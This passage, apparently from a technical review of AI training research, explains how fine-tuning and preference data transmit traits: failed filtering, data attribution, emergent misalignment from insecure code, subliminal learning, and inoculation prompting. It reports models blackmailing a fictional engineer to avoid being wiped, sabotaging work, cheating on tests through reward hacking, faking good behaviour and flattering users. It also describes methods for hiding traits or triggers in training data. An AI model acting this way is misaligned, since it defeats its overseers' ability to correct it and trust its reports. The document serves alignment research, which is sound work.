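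Dropping the date prompts removes their contribution to date confusion, but Gemini's other responses still contribute to it. Swapping in Olmo's responses trains the model against it. Luo and colleagues found the same advantage when they rewrote responses instead of changing weights.

The invented scores reproduce this pattern, but with them, date confusion would jump suddenly as the share of Gemini responses in a random mixture grows. In the experiment, it rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to that share.

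Blackmail followed the same pattern for the 540 roleplay prompts. Google DeepMind thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles, and that student models learn this tendency from its responses. But blackmail was easier to pass on than date confusion. Adding Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts from one safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, increased blackmail. The blackmail results were noisier, and the researchers call all these findings preliminary.

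Olmo is an imperfect comparison for blackmail. It almost never recognised the opportunity, so its behaviour gives little evidence of whether it would blackmail someone if it noticed the chance.

### Which explanations remain

Before the experiments, the researchers had listed seven possible reasons why filtering fails:

| Explanation | What the Gemini experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
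| A teacher passes on traits through unrelated text, but only to students with the same initial parameters (subliminal learning) | Weakened, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash started from different parameters |
| The model learned a complete Gemini persona in pretraining, and fine-tuning recalls it | Weakened in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The model infers from the remaining responses what kind of assistant wrote them, and adopts that assistant's other traits | Still possible, with mild support from the smooth effect of mixing |
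| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, whatever the responses | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Contradicted for date confusion and blackmail, which largely disappeared with Olmo's responses |

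The two best surviving explanations for date confusion and blackmail are hard to tell apart. In the case of dates, the Gemini responses left after filtering might express faint doubts that the grader missed. Or they might express no such doubts but still show that they came from the kind of assistant that has them. A better filter would help only in the first case.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* does not settle this question, but experiments with more strictly selected data can help. *Imprinting* (2026) describes training three student models on correct answers to science and mathematics questions, each from a different version of a teacher model: the original, one that accepts harmful requests and one that avoids them. The questions were the same for all three students, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The researchers conclude that such training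 can still shift a student's behaviour. This makes it less likely that overlooked examples of the trait explain every case.

### Tracing behaviours in preference data

Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, has had more success with preference data. In September 2026, Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, described how Goodfire traced an increase in harmful answers to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

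Olmo's preference training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. InstructGPT's formula for the best probabilities can be solved for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

Putting this into the reward model's loss gives

−ln σ(β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β ln(π(b)/π₀(b)))

where a is the chosen response and b the rejected one. Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. At the start of training, π equals π₀, and the gradient step moves the parameters in proportion to

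∇ ln π(a) − ∇ ln π(b)

Whatever a and b have in common therefore also largely cancels. If both sound like a helpful assistant but only a complies with a harmful request, the step mainly teaches compliance. Supervised fine-tuning has no b to subtract, so the model learns a response's tone, layout and content together.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) uses this contrast to rank examples. After preference training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 often complied with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It had refused these before. The researchers measured how the model's activations differed between its new, compliant responses and its old refusals. They then looked for training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction, and retrained the model after changing the data:

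| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Delete the responses of four of the 20 models that had written the data | 84% |

Many of the highest-ranked pairs looked mislabelled, because the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Deleting these pairs did not hurt the model's general performance, while swapping the chosen and rejected responses slightly lowered its score on school mathematics. Again, reversing the examples had a larger effect than removing them.

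### Predicting and changing what the data teaches

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to behaviours nobody had thought to look for. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. They compared the features of chosen and rejected responses in Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, and predicted which features training would strengthen.

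The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes across groups of features, and 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. The researchers measured these changes on prompts from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for other users' questions.

The predictions revealed that Dolci taught models to comply with some harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction. Bhalla and colleagues compared several fixes, and one called reward shaping worked most consistently across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It replaces the reward r with

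r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted behaviour and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that a harmful answer has a reward of 1 and a score s of 1. With β = 1, InstructGPT's formula multiplies its probability by e, or 2.72, before normalising. With λ = 1 the factor is 1, which is also the most that deleting the example could achieve. With λ = 2 it falls to 0.37, and the model becomes less likely to comply than before training. Reward shaping raised refusals of harmful requests in this way while keeping much of the improvement in general performance.

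Other behaviours were harder to fix. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes how preference training made a model praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, invent links to resources on sensitive topics, and write fan fiction in which characters kill fish by passing gas. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent these three behaviours and a fourth, a tendency to recognise test questions. The best fix reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial. Goodfire sells these methods as part of a product, though its paper reports the failures in detail.

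The model kept writing the fan fiction even after the researchers filtered out examples that matched its typical wording. They found many more of these stories in Olmo's earlier supervised fine-tuning data. The model had probably already learned to write them from that data, and other preference pairs that encouraged fan fiction in general could then lead it to do so.

### Why some filtering works

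Preference data is easier to trace because each example contrasts two responses, but filtering it can still fail. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied Xiao and Aranguri's method to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Removing 60,000 preference pairs, twice as many as in the original experiment, did not reduce sycophancy. The researchers conclude that the signal is spread across the data.

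Whether removing examples works seems to depend at least as much on the kind of behaviour as on the stage of training. The clearest successes on real data, in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, concern whether a model refuses harmful requests. Refusals are easy to recognise, appear mainly on a limited set of prompts, and have an obvious opposite, while sycophancy and presenting both sides can appear in a response to almost anything.

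The experiments also had different goals. Goodfire mostly tried to stop preference training from making an existing assistant worse, and counted a return to the earlier level as success. Deleting the relevant tokens often achieved this for bold type, but it tended to reduce other formatting, such as tables and emoji. Rosser and Lee tried to stop a model from acquiring habits while it was becoming an assistant, but the midtrained model already had most of the habits the filter was supposed to keep out.

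## Insecure code: narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the effect that Rosser and Lee later produced with risky financial advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

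### Six thousand coding tasks

In each example, a user asks for help with a Python task, and the assistant replies with code that an attacker could exploit. The user hasn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant doesn't mention that the code is insecure.

Betley and colleagues tested the model with open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) suspect that the selection explains the gap, which would make the lower figure the better estimate.

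The researchers also fine-tuned models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | Help with the same task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

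The secure dataset shows that training on thousands of programs does not by itself make a model misaligned.

### The same code after a different request

The educational dataset is more informative because its effects differed from those of the insecure dataset, even though the assistant's responses in the two are indistinguishable. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write the code.

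Anthropic's *The persona selection model* turns this idea into a general account. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, and each fine-tuning example then acts as evidence about which of them the assistant is. If h is a possible character, an example with prompt x and response y changes its probability to

p(h | x, y) ∝ p(h) · p(y | x, h)

Here is the rule at work on invented numbers:

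| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Probability after one such example | Chance of writing it for a teacher | Probability after one such example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 97% | 0.1% | 6% | 90% | 97% |
| Malicious in everything | 2% | 50% | 63% | 90% | 2% |
| Malicious only in code | 1% | 50% | 31% | 90% | 1% |

When an assistant writes flawed code without being asked to, the flaw is strong evidence that the assistant isn't honest. If the user requested the flaw, it is no evidence either way, because every character would supply it. The inoculation prompts that Tan and colleagues tested work on the same principle.

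Gradient descent does not follow this rule exactly. If it did, 6,000 examples would rule out the honest character, yet GPT-4o still answered most questions acceptably. *The persona selection model* allows for some of this, since it holds that fine-tuning leaves a range of possible characters, which the conversation narrows further. Anthropic also says it is unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

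Fine-tuning on the educational control dataset can still cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. With the same note, models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model. In GPT-4.1, at least, the educational requests in the training data had confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled that data.

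### Characters from pretraining

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, the base model should already contain some representation of it. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a representation. They first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

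The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave them 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, and steered the model with each by adding its direction to the activations. The most effective feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

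They had searched for features that cause misalignment, so finding some isn't surprising. The stronger evidence is that these features come from ordinary pretraining text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for their sources. The search returned stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting a persona direction before any misaligned fine-tuning.

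Wang and colleagues found further support using reinforcement learning. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it too became broadly misaligned. A reward contains far less information than a written response, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The model's reasoning sometimes included references to adopting a "bad boy" persona.

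The change was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and the same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. So few examples could hardly have taught GPT-4o good behaviour from scratch. The fine-tuning on insecure code had probably left the earlier behaviour in place, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

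A single evil character is still too simple an explanation, because models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the effect of any one feature. The model trained on insecure code was more likely to talk about control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

In the invented table, a character who is malicious in everything and one who is malicious only in code explain the training examples equally well. The first starts out twice as likely as the second and stays twice as likely however many examples of insecure code follow. The training loss does not distinguish the two, so the model's answer to a question about dinner parties depends on its prior, meaning which of the rules that fit the examples became easiest to reach during pretraining.

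*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* directly compares the narrow and general solutions. Models could learn the narrow one, but the general one was more stable and more efficient. To get the narrow solution, the researchers had to add a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original outputs, because the training examples did not discourage changes outside the fine-tuning task.

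Broad misalignment may also appear later in training than the narrow coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task at the last copy before misalignment appeared. They had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Stopping early is therefore an easy precaution, but they counted a copy as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, so a copy they counted as safe could still be slightly misaligned.

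They also replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Other datasets produce it much more easily. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models with only 0.5 billion parameters. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts. Insecure code seems to be one of the weaker causes, perhaps because it resembles ordinary conversation less than bad advice does.

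### Traits in lists of numbers

An expert can recognise insecure code, but fine-tuning data can also pass on a trait without showing any visible sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a student model, which started from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. Afterwards, the student often named the owl as its favourite animal.

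In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and 25,800 lists. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all its parameters, and 87% of the time when they used the smallest possible LoRA correction. They chose the learning rate that gave the strongest preference in each case, so these figures are higher than would usually be expected.

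Penalties on large parameter changes also strengthened the preference, although one would expect a restricted student to pick up fewer side effects. Training on more lists strengthened it too, but repeating the same lists did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suspect that restrictions favour simple solutions, which in this case express the teacher's preference more strongly. A KL penalty narrowed emergent misalignment, so a developer can't assume that one kind of restriction will work against both effects.

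Capabilities can pass from teacher to student in a similar way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer ordinary instructions. A student trained on those answers became better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the base model's accuracy of 26.6%. Sorting the answers by the capability they appear to train would have done little to predict this improvement.

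The lists contain a signal, even if a reader can't see it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, so the student was learning largely from how often the teacher used each number. In OLMo models, it kept only 5% to 36%.

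### Many weak correlations

Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, explain how such faint signals can add up. They set aside the inner workings of the network and consider an enormous table. Each row is a system prompt s, each column is a prompt p with a response r, and each entry is the log-probability of that response. Earlier measurements suggest that about 10,000 dimensions are enough to approximate tables of this kind, a property called low logit rank:

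log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

Here φ(s) and ψ(p, r) are lists of about 10,000 numbers, and the brackets again measure how far the two agree. If ∅ stands for no system prompt, the instruction to love owls shifts the model by

v = φ(s) − φ(∅)

and changes the log-probability of any response by about ⟨v, ψ(p, r)⟩. Fine-tuning without a system prompt moves φ(∅) in a direction that depends on the sum of the training examples' ψ. If that sum points even partly along v, the model begins to act as if it had received the instruction.

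The teacher's number lists do point that way on average. Over the responses that the teacher writes under the system prompt, the average of

log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p)

is the KL divergence between its outputs with and without the prompt, which is never negative. Suppose that each list contributes 0.02 on average, with random variation of about 1. In a single list, the signal is a fiftieth of the noise. Over 10,000 independent lists, the signal adds up to 200, while the noise grows only with the square root of their number, to 100.

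The same reasoning suggests a way to hide a trait in data that nobody wrote for the purpose. Shetty, in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, describes how researchers used OLMo 2 7B to score the pairs in an ordinary preference dataset by

Δ = [log Pr(a | p, s) − log Pr(b | p, s)] − [log Pr(a | p) − log Pr(b | p)]

where a is the chosen response and b the rejected one. The score is high if the system prompt makes the model favour the chosen response more than it otherwise would. They kept the top tenth of the pairs, removed any that were directly related to the target behaviour, and trained models on the rest. In one example, a fine-tuned model compared unexpected bills to an "elephant in the bushes" while giving advice on budgeting. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that pairs chosen in this way strengthen the target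 trait more than random pairs do.

This is a kind of reweighting, and it changes behaviour that none of the chosen examples displays. It also fits the persona account, because v could be the direction of a malicious character as easily as that of an owl lover. A weak point of the theory is its assumption that ψ is nearly the same in different models and barely changes during fine-tuning. If that were fully true, number lists should pass traits between unrelated models about as well as selected preference pairs do.

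### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists worked only when teacher and student shared a base model. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that both start from parameters θ, and that the teacher has moved a small distance to θ + εu. If J is the table of rates at which the outputs change with the parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJu. One gradient step on the squared difference moves the student by ηεJᵀJu, where η is the learning rate. The agreement between this step and the teacher's own direction is

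⟨u, ηεJᵀJu⟩ = ηε‖Ju‖²

which is never negative, whatever the training prompts are about. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the guarantee disappears.

A shared start is helpful but not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that shared their initial parameters, the order of their pretraining data, both or neither:

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
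|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student assigns to the target animal. Some preference transferred even between models that shared neither property, but usually very little.

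In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how the system prompt shifted the teacher's average activations and found that fine-tuning shifted the student's in nearly the same direction. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it was writing numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. For four of the 16 animals they tested on Qwen, adding the direction to the original model never produced a preference, and students did not acquire one either. The student therefore seems to need a usable representation of the trait before fine-tuning starts.

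They also concluded that the effect needs LoRA and an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, such as Adam. But Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small Pythia model trained without either.

### Traces that anyone can read

Narrow fine-tuning also changes a model's activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, including some trained on false facts, bad advice, or numbers generated by a model prompted to love cats. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words, and separately added the averages to the model's activations as it generated text. For the model trained on numbers, the words included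 "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

With these results, an AI agent worked out the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Agents that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports similar success from comparing the scores the two versions give each token.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always representing baking, and there are no documents on other subjects for which this would raise the loss. When they replaced this part of the activations with the original model's, the loss rose on the fine-tuning documents and, in two of the three models tested, fell on ordinary web text.

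Adding pretraining text to the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. For models fine-tuned on 40,000 documents about false facts, adding as few as 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the agents could no longer reliably identify more than the broad topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama.

Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none, so the researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for chat-tuned ones. The warning applies to most of the evidence on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, which comes from models trained on a single kind of example. A persona feature that stands out after training on 6,000 examples of bad advice may be much harder to find after training on two million varied conversations.

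### What mixing leaves behind

Varied data can also hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. But when asked to format its answers as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better than mixing them. After 10,000 conversations, the rate with the Python format fell to 0.41%, which was still higher than the rate without the format.

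In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model had learned from the harmless recipes to behave well in general, but the data didn't specify whether the exception covered only fish recipes or anything to do with the sea.

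## Claude: putting reasons into the training data

The poisoned fish recipes fitted a narrow rule and a broad one equally well. A developer who wants a model to learn a particular rule can try stating it in the training data. Anthropic did this with its Claude models after finding that they sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on examples in which Claude explained its good conduct worked much better than training on examples that only showed it.

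### The blackmail test

In one scenario, an AI agent handles a company's email. Its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests. From the emails it learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can let the wipe go ahead or threaten to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research. Two other scenarios tempt the agent to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

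Kutasov and colleagues mostly worked with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the scenarios could not have appeared in their pretraining data.

The researchers blame a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, Claude read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in its pretraining text. Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

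### Good behaviour with and without reasons

The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, then respond to them, and kept about 10,000 responses in which Claude declined to use those means. In a second version, they added instructions to the prompt, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, which led Claude to discuss its ethical obligations at more length. They removed these instructions before training.

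In a third dataset, a person faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user, a security architect for a power grid, wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to name a new limit and says that decision belongs with the operations team, the company's leaders and perhaps regulators. It suggests ways to speed up approval and asks what caused an earlier automated blackout.

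The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour across the three test scenarios:

| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

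The second and third rows are the closest comparison. Claude always behaves well in both datasets, and the situations are very similar, but the fuller reasoning made the training much more effective. Training on the advice achieved the same result as training on the largest set, with a twenty-eighth of the text.

Most of the advice's effect came from one step in writing it. After drafting a response, Claude read the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act) and rewrote the response to fit. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

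This is strong evidence that the content of the responses matters, but weaker evidence that the reasons in them are the part that matters. A rewrite can improve the advice, tone and reasons at once. The plainer responses to cases like the test also contained some reasons. In one, the agent declines to sabotage a rival because doing so would compromise its integrity.

Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself, so it could already produce such responses with the right text in its context. As with LIMA, the training may mainly have made them the model's default.

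### A better score without better behaviour elsewhere

Anthropic also runs an automated assessment that checks models for a broader set of failures. Training on cases like the test did not improve the results of this assessment, even with the larger dataset. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

Training cases that resemble the test are ambiguous in the same way as the insecure code. A model can fit them by learning not to harm people in pursuit of a goal, or by learning to decline whenever an AI agent finds compromising material in this kind of story. Either rule produces the training responses and a good test score, but only the first helps in an audit that presents different situations.

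The narrow rule a model could learn from the advice data is to give careful advice to people with dilemmas, and that rule would not stop an agent from blackmailing Kyle. So when the blackmail rate falls after this training, the cause must be something the two situations share. The training is meant to produce the spillover that Awasthi and colleagues studied as a side effect. The test also remains useful evidence about situations that nobody trained on.

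Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the test, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from those cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model starting with Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score proves little, because it too was trained on cases like the test.

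### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution directly. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe it as a 20,000-word document that sets out Claude's values, character and ethical framework. Kutasov's team had Claude write documents that discuss the constitution or fit a world in which it exists. These took forms found in a pretraining corpus, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, then split them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote, revised and scored documents for each. The team trained a base model on the results, then on a small set of ordinary chats so that it could act as an assistant.

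A mixture of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large dataset with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail, in models with very little chat training, so they can't be compared with the 22% and 1% in the table.

The stories show an AI acting in line with the constitution, and a narrator can explain its reasons. In a first experiment, 14 million tokens of such stories lowered misalignment, though none was about blackmail. The researchers later wrote roughly 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which an AI sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological themes matter or whether any stories about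 a kind AI would work as well.

When the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers, models recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more about it. The researchers suggest this is because base models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

Models that had learned the constitution better also blackmailed less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had learned the document's values as well as its wording. But both results improved with the number of documents, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one caused the other. The models also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, so a model can evidently learn what Claude believes without fully applying it to itself. This gap remained even in Opus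 4.5.

The benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Versions first trained on the documents continued to do better than a version that was not. However, this stage used only tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the benefits would survive long training on tasks that reward cheating.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting, the method Tan and colleagues used in their experiment with Spanish and capital letters, also adds an explanation to the training data, but it does so to keep the model from learning a trait that the training responses show. Two teams published the method in October 2025. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. The trained model answered unrelated prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French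 about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only, the trained model never answered in Spanish.

The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tried the method on more practical problems. They trained the base model Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that cheat. In one task, the program should find a number's smallest prime divisor, but the only test given has 10 as the input and 2 as the answer. The cheating program returns 2 for every input. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to cheat. When the prompts included a request for code that works only on the given test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four wordings of this request, it did better than before training, although every solution it had trained on was a cheat. It had probably learned the format and syntax of a good answer from those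 solutions.

Wichers and colleagues sketch the mechanism in a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the change in how often the model shows the trait under an ordinary prompt is

ΔT = k (T* − T_line)

Here T* is how often the model shows the trait once it fully fits the training data, and T_line is how often the original model shows it when the prompt contains the line. The difference is how much training still has to change that rate, and k is the fraction of the change that carries over to prompts without the line.

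Suppose that the training data always cheat, and that the original model cheats 5% of the time. With no added line, k is 1 and training raises the rate to 100%. Suppose instead that an added line makes the original model cheat 85% of the time, and that k is 0.5. Training then raises the rate with the line by only 15 points. Half of that increase carries over to prompts without the line, where the model ends up cheating 12.5% of the time. With an irrelevant line and the same k, training would raise the rate by 95 points, and the model would end up cheating 52.5% of the time without the line.

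The formula predicts that lines that bring out the trait more strongly before training will suppress it better afterwards. Across four experiments, the two effects had correlations of 0.57 for cheating in another model, 0.57 for agreeing with users' wrong answers, 0.69 for abusive Reddit replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Tan and colleagues found further support by first teaching a model that Bob speaks Spanish. The line "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, while a similar line about Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

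Qwen 2 fits less well, because none of the lines made the original model cheat, yet they still reduced cheating after training. By the formula, the benefit must have come from a small k, meaning that the model had learned to associate the trait with the line being present. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that this happens in many such experiments and can also weaken the wanted trait. Rewording the line restored the wanted trait but also increased the unwanted one. This association can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant lines worked much less well than relevant ones.

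Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made misbehavior more likely when someone asked for it.

Both teams tested only supervised fine-tuning. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reinforcement learning, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks from training also began to sabotage work and fake good behaviour. Ordinary safety training with chats corrected its behaviour in chats but not when it worked as an agent, a gap similar to the one in Claude 4's training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misalignment,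 even though it still learned to cheat.

### Spreading a lesson and containing one

Each method states something that examples alone leave unclear. The reasons in Claude's advice express a principle that also applies in other situations. The inoculation line gives an explanation for bad behaviour that applies only in that context, which makes the model less likely to behave badly elsewhere.

Claude's reasons and the inoculation line also enter the training loss differently. The reasons are part of the response, so the model is trained to produce them. The inoculation line is part of the prompt, so it affects the loss only by changing how likely the model already is to give the response. To write their cases with fuller reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues used an instruction to get the response and then deleted the instruction, so the model had to learn to respond that way without being told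 to. Inoculation adds an instruction to the prompt for an existing response, so the model has less to learn.

The researchers also trained Claude with a prompt that told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, followed by a response in which it behaved well. This reduced misalignment more than the same training without the prompt. Wichers and colleagues' formula predicts this result because training has more to correct when the prompt makes bad behaviour likely and the response shows none.

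In every case, a person has to know which lesson to describe, though an inoculation line can be fairly vague. Tan and colleagues weakened a hidden trigger for misaligned answers with a line that mentioned only "an unusual token" and didn't identify the token or the examples that contained it. They still had to know that the data might contain a trigger.

The loss still gives a token in Claude's explanation of why blackmail is wrong the same weight as a token in a polite opening. The advice data contain no actions by an AI agent, so a model that recites good reasons but ignores them when acting could fit the data just as well as one that follows them. The fall in blackmail is evidence that Claude learned more than how to recite reasons, but this evidence comes from tests outside the training procedure.

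### How far the lessons carry

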